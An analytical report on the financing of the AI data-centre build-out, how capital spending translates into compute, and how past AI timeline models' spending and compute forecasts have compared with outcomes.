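S&P Global argues that the AI build-out does not yet rely on the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile. Capex is higher relative to depreciation than it was then, but the companies spending the money started with far more cash. In 2021, S&P 500 companies held 3.3 times their annual capex in cash, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak. CFO Dive adds that the companies leading the spending remain highly profitable.

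Telecom carriers depended more on outside money during their boom than the largest hyperscalers do now. Light Reading's *Optical Oracle* attributes the spending of 1999 and 2000 to venture capital, Wall Street and loans from equipment makers, and the Dallas Fed describes a flood of new carriers and unprecedented debt. Level 3's capex was four times its revenue, and some other carriers spent 30–40% of revenue or more at the peak, compared with a historical norm of 20%. The five largest hyperscalers will spend about 38% of revenue in 2026, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*, but they generate so much more cash from each dollar of revenue that their operations still cover nearly all of that spending.

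The large technology companies now spending on AI have customers, whereas Level 3 was building for traffic that didn't exist. Third-quarter cloud revenue rose 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google, and Microsoft alone has $677 billion of contracted revenue that it hasn't yet booked. Phillips (2026) notes in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta has $82 billion of cash and securities, so a small quarterly deficit doesn't endanger it.

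The reassurance in S&P Global's argument depends on the word "yet", and its evidence is quickly becoming outdated. The cash ratio dates from 2021 and has been falling since. American hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025. S&P Global itself names the shift from cash to debt before the investment has paid off as the main risk. S&P Global Ratings expects six hyperscalers to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery before 2029. It also warns that joint ventures, separate borrowing companies and guarantees are making the debts harder to assess. In projecting a recovery, it assumes that revenue will grow faster and capex growth will slow around 2028. Analysts have predicted that slowdown too early every year since 2023.

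Some of the contracted demand is also less secure than it looks. AI labs have signed for much of the new capacity, and they pay for it partly with money from Amazon, Nvidia and other suppliers. Equipment makers financed telecoms carriers in a similar way in the 1990s, and when the carriers failed, the equipment makers lost both their customers and the money they had lent them. The hyperscalers could survive such a loss more easily than Level 3 could, but they would still have a strong reason to stop building for a while, and a timeline model's forecast depends on whether they keep building.

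On balance, the financing makes a telecoms-style wave of bankruptcies unlikely among the hyperscalers, but it makes a sharp cut in spending more likely than it was a year ago. Because the companies no longer rely only on their own cash, shareholders and lenders now have to believe in the plan as well as executives, and shareholders are showing doubts. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% the day after its October results, and that Nasdaq 100 companies lost over $1 trillion in value the next day. Weak guidance from Intel contributed to the Nasdaq fall, so capex wasn't the only cause.

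A forecaster watching for a turn should probably look at credit first. Manish Kabra, a strategist at Société Générale, advises investors in hyperscalers to "watch CDS, not EPS". Credit default swaps (CDS) insure lenders against default, and their price rises when lenders become nervous. Earnings per share (EPS) can keep growing for years after cash runs short, because companies spread the cost of equipment over its working life. The next sign would be a company lowering its plans for the following year because of cost rather than late deliveries. Capex would be among the last figures to fall. Telecoms carriers kept paying for networks through 2001 under contracts they had signed in better times, and Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments could keep its spending high long after its executives wanted to cut it.

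## How much computing power a dollar of spending buys

A forecaster who predicts spending correctly can still get compute wrong, because prices, delays and the division of chips between users can all change. Suppose a timeline model assumes $600 billion of annual AI spending and companies spend $900 billion, 50% more. If everything they buy costs 20% more than the modeler assumed, the $900 billion buys what $750 billion would have bought at the expected prices, so compute exceeds the forecast by only 25%. If spending had matched the forecast, the same price increase would have left compute about 17% below it.

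### From a data-centre budget to a training run

The table gives recent values for each link between a dollar and a training run.

| Link | Recent value | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking as a share of AI data-centre cost | 56–68% | Probably rising with memory prices |
| Peak performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.4 trillion bit-operations a second | Up 49% a year to the end of 2025 |
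| Delay from chip sale to operation | One to two quarters | Longer where power is short |
| OpenAI's share of working AI compute | 11% | Rising |
| Five leading labs' share of working AI compute | 38% | Probably rising |
| Research and training as a share of OpenAI's compute | About half | Lower than in 2024 |

The low end of the first range comes from the assumptions in Lee and Greenbaum's scenario. They price an Nvidia chip and its share of the server at $80,500 and allot it 3 kilowatts of power. At their costs for buildings ($15 million a megawatt) and new power supply ($2,500 a kilowatt), the chip and server make up 56–60% of the total, depending on whether the building cost covers power for cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the total cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or 68%, is computing hardware. *How much does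 a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives the brokerage Bernstein's estimate, which is consistent with Epoch AI's because it puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the total.

A modeler has to check whether a cost per gigawatt counts total facility power or only the power used by computing equipment. The same Epoch AI data centres cost only about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, because that total includes electricity for cooling and other overheads. Confusing the two figures produces a log error of 0.38, more than the consensus error for 2024 or 2025.

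AI servers also take a smaller share of a hyperscaler's whole capex than of a single AI data centre's cost. 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that the world's AI servers will be worth $479 billion in 2026, half the $957 billion it expects nine cloud companies to spend on capex. CoreWeave and Tesla also buy AI servers, so the servers must make up less than half of the nine companies' capex.

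Price-performance has improved quickly but unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations a second (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each), or about 90 billion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A training run that achieved 30% of this peak would get 26 billion, so the round figure of 20 billion used earlier was reasonable. These prices cover the chip or module without the rest of the server, and the data end just before prices rose in 2026.

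The delay between buying a chip and using it matters because the stock of chips is growing fast. By Epoch AI's count, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were operating if chips start work one quarter after sale, but only 12 million if they take two quarters. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025, but faster installation helps only if the building has power. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) describes a large backlog at North American AI data centres that can't get enough electricity.

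Most working AI chips are not used for frontier labs' research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's at 1.58 million, Anthropic's at 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab's at 1.00 million and SpaceXAI's at 0.62 million. Together, the five labs had about 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents then working. The estimates are uncertain, especially for labs inside larger companies, and DeepMind's 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

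Of each dollar spent on AI data centres, about 60 cents buys servers, and OpenAI uses perhaps 6.5 cents' worth of them. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest to serve users, so about 3 cents' worth goes to research and training. The final training run of a leading model uses a fraction of that. In 2024, research and training took the larger share of OpenAI's compute, and most of that share went to experiments rather than final runs. A lab can change the fraction used for final runs without anyone spending more, and Anthropic kept most of its 2026 runs small while its spending rose sharply.

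### How much of the growth is inflation

Much of the recent increase in spending forecasts reflects higher prices. TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 spending growth from 50% to 60%, mainly because of higher prices and advance payments rather than additional machines. For a given 2026 total, this revision raises 2027 spending by 6.7%. A modeler who converted that spending to compute at the old prices would also raise their estimate of new compute by 6.7%, but that additional compute may not exist.

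TrendForce's revisions for 2026 follow the same pattern. Between August and October, it raised its spending forecast by 8%, but raised its forecast for growth in AI server shipments only from 31% (Evertiq, *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026*, 2026) to 32.2%. Very little of the extra money can go on additional servers, though some may go on better servers or on buildings.

TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow by almost 36% in 2027 and their value by more than 90%, which implies about 41% more revenue per server. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) reports that spending on all servers rose 52% in the second quarter of 2026 while unit sales rose 15.4%, so the average server cost 32% more. But new servers often contain more or better chips than old ones, so revenue per server overstates inflation. IDC attributes most of the growth to richer configurations as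 well as component costs. A timeline model needs the price of a given amount of computing, which none of these figures measures directly.

Memory is the clearest case of real inflation. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) reports that contract prices for server DRAM, the main working memory, rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and forecasts a further rise of about 270% in 2026. The two increases together would make the same memory about six times as expensive. In April, Gartner (2026) had forecast a 125% rise in DRAM prices for 2026. The two forecasts cover somewhat different products, but the gap suggests that forecasters have had as much trouble predicting component prices as predicting spending.

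TrendForce also says that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe. It implies about $0.9 trillion of memory, but TrendForce values all the world's servers that year at about $1.1 trillion. That would leave about a fifth of server spending for processors and all other components. It would also leave too little capex for buildings and power equipment, which make up about a third of an AI data centre's cost. A modeler can accept the price rises without accepting these shares.

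Memory prices affect the cost of AI chips through high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts HBM at 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, and TrendForce thinks HBM prices could rise 70–140% in 2027. How much that adds to a chip's price depends on how the seller sets its prices. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so components account for at most a quarter of the price. Its chips would cost roughly 11–22% more if it passed on only the added memory cost, and 44–88% more if it kept the same percentage margin.

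Morgan Stanley's July forecast falls within the lower range. 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍* reports that the bank raised its capex forecasts for five companies by 9% for 2027 and 10% for 2028. The bank cited longer construction times and a rise of about 20% in GPU costs. If chips make up about half of capex, a 20% rise in their cost adds about 10% to the total. That would account for the whole revision, so the added spending may buy no additional compute.

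Company disclosures suggest that rising prices have contributed significantly to the growth in spending but are far from its main cause. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion it planned to spend to higher component prices, according to TrendForce (2026). That is 13% of a budget that had more than doubled. EconoTimes reports that Dell's AI server revenue doubled in a year mainly because Dell sold more units, with higher prices contributing less.

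Labs that rent chips also pay more. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% in 2026, which cuts the compute a given rental budget buys by about 23%. Long contracts protect labs from some of this increase, but labs pay the higher price for new capacity.

A 20% price rise cuts a normal year's improvement in price-performance from 49% to 24%. The most likely mistake is to combine a 2026 spending forecast, which includes the higher prices, with a price-performance trend that ended in 2025. If spending grew 70%, this mistake would lead to an estimate of 2.5 times as much new compute as the year before, instead of the correct 2.1 times.

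The error could later reverse. Lee and Greenbaum expect memory makers to expand and prices to return to normal, and some supply contracts signed since the second quarter of 2026 already include price ceilings. If memory became cheap again in 2028, capex could fall short of forecasts while purchases of computing power stayed on track. Prepayments made in 2027 would widen the capex shortfall.

### Why larger projects take longer

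In an essay that uses figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow even if investors remained willing to pay. A company that doesn't know what a thousandfold increase in compute will earn won't buy it all at once. It will scale up perhaps tenfold, release a product, see what it earns and then decide on the next step. The time this takes depends on the lead time, from planning a project to deploying the model, and larger projects have longer lead times. The essay gives these estimates:

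| Main constraint | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

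Lead time grows by about a year with each tenfold increase in scale. OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute. If that kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. The essay's estimate, which accounts for longer lead times, is around 2035.

The five-year delay is longer than the table might suggest. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding a year for each would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by less than two years. The essay gets five years by letting the extra time accumulate as investment grows. The delay therefore depends heavily on how long companies wait for returns on one stage before starting the next.

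The essay also gives reasons to doubt that. Investors might learn to judge a model's economic value from benchmarks before anyone deploys it. Builders might work faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, or apply for permits before they have funding. Governments could pay to speed things up, and robots or AI designers might eventually make the work faster too. The essay also expresses uncertainty about the size of the effect. The main text gives a year per tenfold increase, but the caveats give eight months as the estimate and four as plausible. The essay still concludes that a slowdown is likely.

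Labs have since grown faster than the essay's trend would imply with no adjustment for lead times. OpenAI budgeted three times as much for compute in 2026 as in 2025, while the essay extrapolated 2.2-fold growth. Companies haven't waited for one stage to pay off before ordering the next, as Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments shows. They have also learned about returns sooner than the essay assumed. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, long before many of its planned data centres were due to open.

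Construction times have been close to the essay's estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about 2.1 years. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The essay gave late 2029 or 2030 for the cluster, but the dates may refer to different stages of the project. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

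Some evidence does support the essay. Morgan Stanley thinks data-centre construction times are lengthening to three years, and power shortages are already delaying work. Growth in the compute of newly sold chips has also slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, although 2023 included a one-off surge after ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

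On balance, the essay's argument about lead times has been wrong about the first year or so, but it hasn't been tested at the higher spending levels where it matters most. OpenAI's $50 billion budget for 2026 is still small enough that labs mostly need data centres and upgraded factories. New factories become the constraint at several hundred billion dollars, and nobody can build one in 122 days. A modeler could reasonably leave lead times out of a forecast to 2028, then include a delay shorter than the essay's five years.

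### Growing by taking a larger share

For now, a leading lab's compute can grow faster than the world's because the lab can take chips that would have gone to someone else. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. The lab's demand for compute pushes up the price of renting it, and customers with less revenue or less patient investors drop out of the market.

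Epoch AI uses an example to show how long leading labs can keep growing their compute faster than the world total. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It would double in about 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five. If all five leading labs grew at that rate from a combined 38%, they would reach 80% in 2.6 years, around the middle of 2028.

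The labs' share of the world's AI compute can't exceed 100%, and the practical limit is lower because companies also need AI chips for advertising, recommendations and other people's models. Once the labs approach that limit, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Fourfold annual growth would then require spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even if price-performance kept improving by 49% a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, AI capex would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

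So growth in lab compute could slow sharply around 2028–2030 without any fall in spending, and a forecaster who had predicted capex perfectly would miss the slowdown. If a lab's compute growth dropped from 3.6-fold to 2.5-fold a year, a threshold five years away would arrive about 0.9 years late if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, and 2 years late if it depends on compute fully. The delay would be shorter if the slowdown began later. Labs could still expand their training runs somewhat by giving them a larger share of their compute, but that share has a limit too.

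According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, twice the current growth rate for newly sold compute. Developers made up the difference by using a larger share of the available chips at once and training for longer. A modeler who extends the fivefold trend to 2035 assumes that developers can keep increasing both.

### Physical indicators

Inflation distorts dollar figures but not counts of chips, buildings and power connections. Some of these counts also give earlier warning of spending. Servers are the largest part of an AI data centre's cost, and companies install them near the end of construction, so a half-built site indicates spending still to come. The timings in the table are rough.

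| Indicator | Timing relative to capex | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-factory and packaging capacity | Leads by one to several years | Shows what suppliers could make, which buyers may not want |
| Power permits and sites under construction | Lead by up to about two years | Projects slip, and computing power per watt changes |
| Server orders and backlogs | Lead by months to over a year | Buyers can order too much |
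| Chip shipments | Lead slightly or coincide | Chips may wait for power |
| Working capacity | Lags by a quarter or more | Outsiders can rarely see it |

Chip shipments are the closest substitute for spending, but counting chips misses changes in computing power per chip. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. Peak computing power is also an incomplete measure. In one year, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

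Published unit forecasts disagree nearly as much as spending forecasts do. Lee (2026), in *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion*, reports that the Taiwanese research institute MIC expects AI server shipments to grow 17.8% in 2027, about half of TrendForce's 36%. MIC puts the total at 5.4 million servers and DIGITIMES at 4.65 million. Some forecasts also can't serve as an independent check on hyperscalers' spending guidance because they assume it is correct. IDC's baseline for servers, for example, assumes that hyperscalers spend what they have announced.

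Dell recorded $16.4 billion of AI server revenue in the quarter to July 2026 and ended the quarter with a backlog of $95 billion, nearly six quarters of sales at that rate. Because orders come before shipments, the backlog is useful evidence about 2027, but a shortage can inflate a backlog, as computer makers' excess orders in 2000 show.

Packaging capacity is a good measure of how many advanced chips the industry can finish, but it doesn't guarantee demand for them. The 2023 forecast of packaging capacity that Bajarin reviewed was far too low.

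Power capacity under construction can be used to forecast computing power further ahead, but it understates growth because each generation of chips performs more computation per watt. OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its computing power grew about 17-fold. At the largest single sites, power capacity doubles every ten months and computing power every seven. These figures imply that computing power per watt rises by about 34% a year at OpenAI and 43% a year at the largest sites.

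Morgan Stanley expects computing capacity to rise from about 30 gigawatts in 2025 to 120 in 2028, or 59% a year. With the same gains per watt, compute would grow 2.1- to 2.3-fold a year, even though the bank expects capex at the five companies in its forecast to rise only 17% in 2028. Compute can therefore grow quickly for a few years while spending is nearly flat, because new chips add to those already running.

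The power figures have to cover AI alone. In May TrendForce expected all the world's data centres together to reach about 155 gigawatts in 2026, up 29%, according to a release reposted by ohsem.me (2026). Ordinary servers still account for much of that total, so its growth rate is a poor measure of growth in AI compute.

Satellite images and building permits give the most independent evidence because they don't rely on what companies tell investors. Analysts can often see a roof or a row of cooling units a year or more before the chips arrive. Epoch AI uses these sources to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. However, analysts can't see which chips are inside the buildings or which lab is using them, and large sites are easier to find than small ones.

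To forecast computing power over the next six months, forecasters should prefer chip shipments, weighted by performance and lagged by a quarter or two to allow for the time before the chips are in use. For six months to two years ahead, they should prefer data centers under construction, and check that planned capacity against how many chips and how much memory suppliers can make. The smaller of planned capacity and chip supply sets the limit, because new computing power requires both chips and a powered site to run them.

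For forecasts two to four years ahead, modelers can still use power contracts and factory expansions to estimate how much computing power could be built, but they need spending projections to judge how much of it companies will pay for. Beyond four years, they no longer have this physical evidence, because a chip factory takes four to five years to build and many of the factories that would supply the early 2030s don't exist yet. They then have only projected spending and a price-performance trend, and should give each its own range of error.

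## How timeline models' own spending assumptions have fared

Modelers have made their own forecasts of spending and price-performance since at least 2020, so we can now compare them with several years of outcomes. Their spending forecasts have been about as accurate as Wall Street's, and in one case more accurate. They made larger mistakes in forecasting the speed of algorithmic progress and the share of spending that would go into a single training run.

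### Cotra's billion-dollar training run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast called Bio Anchors. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, defined as AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. The forecast date was when a developer could afford that much compute, so Cotra also had to estimate how much the most expensive training run would cost in each future year.

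According to Hadshar's comparison, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Cotra assumed that the largest training run in 2020 cost perhaps $2–8 million and that spending would double about every six months, reaching $1 billion by 2025. By 2040 a company would pay $100 billion for a run, which implies a doubling roughly every two years. Spending would eventually level off at a cap of 1% of the largest country's GDP, less than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project (1.7% of a year's GDP over five years) or Apollo (3.6% over four).

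The billion-dollar training run that Cotra forecast seems not to have happened on time. Epoch AI put the cost of training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at about $400 million. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a best guess, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company did a substantially larger run in the following year. If both estimates are right, Cotra's forecast was 2.5 times too high, a log error of −0.9. At the growth rates used earlier, an error of that size would move a forecast date by less than five months. Cotra also wrote that excitement about deep learning would support runs costing a few hundred million dollars before they had shown much commercial value, which is roughly what happened.

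Total spending grew much faster than Cotra expected, but the largest single training run cost less than she forecast. She guessed that by about 2040 an AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model, using its cash and borrowing 10–50% of its market value. Companies were committing money on that scale 14 years early. Amazon alone plans $220 billion of capex in 2026, and Anthropic has signed for $900 billion of computing. These sums cover much more than one project, however, and GPT-4.5 took only about 6% of the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. If Cotra had known in 2020 how large capex would be in 2026, and had raised her estimate of training-run spending to match, her forecast for 2025 would have been less accurate.

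Cotra's growth rate after 2025, a doubling every two years, may turn out too low. It equals growth of 1.4× a year, but the cost of the largest runs had been growing about 2.5× a year. If that trend had continued from $400 million in early 2025, the largest runs would have overtaken Cotra's path by late 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 runs small, so the old trend in run costs may have ended even as total spending accelerated.

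### The forecasting tournament

Two years after Cotra, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast some of the same quantities in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts on existential risk and related topics. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost about $35 million. At the high end of the group's range, it would cost about $70 million, and spending would then take more than six years to double.

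These forecasts were probably already too low when the forecasters submitted them. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, but OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 that summer, at an estimated cost of $50 million to $100 million. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 two months into 2025, so it may count as a 2024 run. If it does, the superforecasters' estimate was too low by a factor of 11, a log error of +2.4. Their error was much larger than Cotra's, even though they had more recent information and a shorter forecast horizon.

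The forecasters' written reasons, which Hadshar quotes, show how they went wrong. One team noted that the cost of training "seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure" for several years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google or a shortage of training text, and one predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. A minority expected more spending and cited competition between rich companies. Most forecasters failed to see that the spending trend was changing, in the same year that analysts were preparing for a pause in cloud spending.

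The tournament also relied on poor data. Labs had become secretive about their largest models, so Cotra had assumed that the biggest unreleased training run was two to eight times larger than the biggest published one, but the forecasters mostly used published costs. On a related question about the price of computing, five of the eight forecasters on one team used an outdated Wikipedia article, and so predicted higher prices for 2024 than buyers were already paying.

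Small differences in these inputs can greatly change a long-range model's results. Cotra's own settings gave about a 46% chance that someone could afford the compute for transformative AI by 2050. With the superforecasters' figures for spending, hardware prices and algorithms, the same model gives 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, which moves the median date from about 2050 to about 2090. Slow spending growth contributes most to that difference. Lowering the spending figure from $1 billion to $35 million would by itself delay the forecast by only a few years, even at slow growth rates, but the effect of a lower growth rate compounds every year over the decades the model covers.

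### Davidson's model and Crox's report card

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy succeeded Bio Anchors and added the effect of AI on its own development. It simulates software and hardware research along with rising spending on training runs, so the spending path is partly an output of the model. In 2025 John Crox compared its settings with newer data from Epoch AI.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra and Davidson were "pretty close" on spending and price-performance but far too low on algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year when the real rate was 200%. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but it grew 10.7×, the product of 3.6× from compute and 3.0× from algorithms. According to the retrospective, using the observed rates moves Davidson's date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

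The spending forecast looks less accurate by Crox's own figures. Davidson's settings had world output growing 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips growing 19% and the share of chips used for training growing 55%. Multiplied together, these rates give 1.9× annual growth in training spending. The table compares the original settings with the rates Crox took from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Davidson's settings | Crox's update |
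|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 1.9× | 2.5× |
| Hardware price-performance | "Very slowly" | 1.35–1.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 1.25× | About 3× |
| Effective compute | About 2.5× | About 12× |

On these numbers, algorithms account for a little over half of the logarithmic gap between 2.5× and 12×. On the retrospective's numbers, they account for about three-quarters. The two accounts use different figures for what Davidson expected, 2.5× and 3.6×, and Crox's is easier to check because it follows from the model's settings. The difference between growth of 1.9× and 2.5× a year is small in a single year but compounds to a factor of four over five years.

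Better growth rates alone also don't bring the date to 2030. Crox, who gives the model's original date as 2040, changed two things and reported the effect of each:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The compute requirement is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do all economic tasks. Crox cut it 5,000-fold, from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, after judging that AI systems in late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That estimate is much less certain than a growth rate, and Crox treated anything from 1% to 10% as plausible. Using optimistic and pessimistic values for all the inputs gave dates from 2026 to about 2035, with an average around 2030.

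If the five or six years gained from faster growth are divided in proportion to the logarithms, the error in spending growth accounts for about one year. This estimate is rough because the model has feedback loops, but another of Crox's tests also shows a small effect. Davidson's model assumes that world spending on chips grows faster once AI's economic potential becomes obvious. Raising that growth rate from 19% to 40% a year made takeoff, the period of rapid progress toward full automation, happen only about four months sooner.

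Crox's update included a new spending forecast that is already out of date. Crox expected compute growth to slow from 2025 because keeping up the pace beyond 2030 would require each company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which Crox thought unlikely unless human-level AI seemed very close. In the central scenario, the data centres that train the best models of 2027 cost about $10 billion to build. A one-gigawatt AI data centre now costs about four times that, and Crox later agreed that $10 billion looked too low. But if final training runs use only about 5% of a lab's compute, as GPT-4.5's did, the forecast may be more accurate for the part of a data centre that one run occupies.

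The low estimate of algorithmic progress came mostly from one study, in which researchers retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. They found that the compute needed to match the oldest model halved every 16 months, or 1.7× progress a year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3× because she expected progress to be faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than toward transformative AI. She should have raised it instead, because, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching a 2012 image model was an easy one. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

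Some of the error attributed to algorithms may come from the low compute forecast. If better algorithms depend on scale and experiments, a model that forecasts slow growth in compute should also forecast slower algorithmic progress. Neither Cotra's model nor the comparison of growth rates can separate these two sources of error.

Wider ranges would have helped. Cotra let readers change the inputs, but the model still gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised it for using single values for price-performance and algorithmic progress instead of distributions that change over time. The same criticism applies to any model that treats a single spending projection as known.

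### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within about two years. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the scenario's figures for chips, power and money. It projected that world AI compute would grow 2.25× a year to the end of 2027, from a 1.35× annual gain from better chips multiplied by a 1.65× gain from larger production. The leading lab's share of that compute would also grow about 1.5× a year, so its own compute would grow 3.4× a year.

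Dean based the forecast mainly on the supply chain. Chip factories had plenty of spare capacity, so the limits were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6× a year, and SK Hynix, the largest maker of this memory, expected demand to grow at the same rate. Dean in effect treated these figures as cautious, assuming that both companies would beat them and double output each year, then took off about a sixth because newer products are harder to make.

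The table compares the forecast with outcomes and the latest estimates. The 2026 spending figure is TrendForce's $479 billion for AI servers divided by 56–68%, the share of a data centre's cost that goes on computing hardware. The figures for the leading company are OpenAI's, and the one for 2026 is its budget.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome or estimate | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold by the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 20 million | +0.11 |
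| Yearly growth in world AI compute | 2.25× | 2.6× | +0.14 |
| World spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | $700–850 billion | +0.15 to +0.35 |
| Leader's spending on compute, 2025 | $16 billion | $17 billion | +0.06 |
| Leader's spending on compute, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion | +0.22 |
| World AI data-centre power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | 30 GW | +0.69 |
| Largest training run by February 2026 (operations) | 4 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^26 | −2.6 |

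Dean's spending forecasts are among the best from this period. They imply that AI data-centre spending will grow 50% in 2026. Nine months later, with far more information, Wall Street expected hyperscaler capex to grow only 34–36% that year, and it is on course to grow 75%. Futuriom, writing in the same month as Dean, expected a fall. AI data-centre spending and hyperscaler capex aren't identical, but Dean's estimate, based on what suppliers could build, was closer than those of analysts who relied on company announcements. Dean did use company guidance to divide 2025's chips among their owners, and the companies later exceeded that guidance.

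Which company counts as the leader matters less than it might, because Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter, which matches Dean's figure for the leader. Anthropic's total for 2026 will probably be lower, since it spent more slowly in the first half.

Dean's forecast for chips was nearly right, but the forecast for power was only half the actual figure. Dean allowed 750 watts for each H100-equivalent, while 30 GW shared among 20 million of them is 1,500 watts each. Some of the gap may come from differences in what people count as AI capacity. Even so, anyone who estimated the number of chips by dividing the actual power by Dean's 750 watts would have got twice the actual number.

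The scenario's largest miss by far was the size of the training run. It had a lab finishing a run of 4 × 10^27 operations by February 2026. Dean thought OpenAI's largest pretraining run of 2024 had used about 3 × 10^26, and if no lab had gone much beyond that a year later, the forecast was 13 times too high. The forecast assumed that OpenAI would keep spending 40% of its compute on training runs. Labs did get the money and chips, but they seem to have used them for experiments, many smaller runs and serving customers.

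The AI Futures Project has graded the scenario twice. In February 2026 it found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the forecast pace, while growth in compute was "mostly on pace" apart from the largest training run. A lack of spending therefore can't explain why progress was slower than forecast. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and counting each prediction equally would have raised the average pace from about 65% to 75%. The project gave compute less weight because most of its uncertainty about dates comes from how capable a given amount of compute makes AI. In August its estimate rose to 70–90%, after it dropped the old compute predictions.

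Future compute growth affects the group's dates. At 65% of the forecast pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly everything) would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, roughly six months to a year later.

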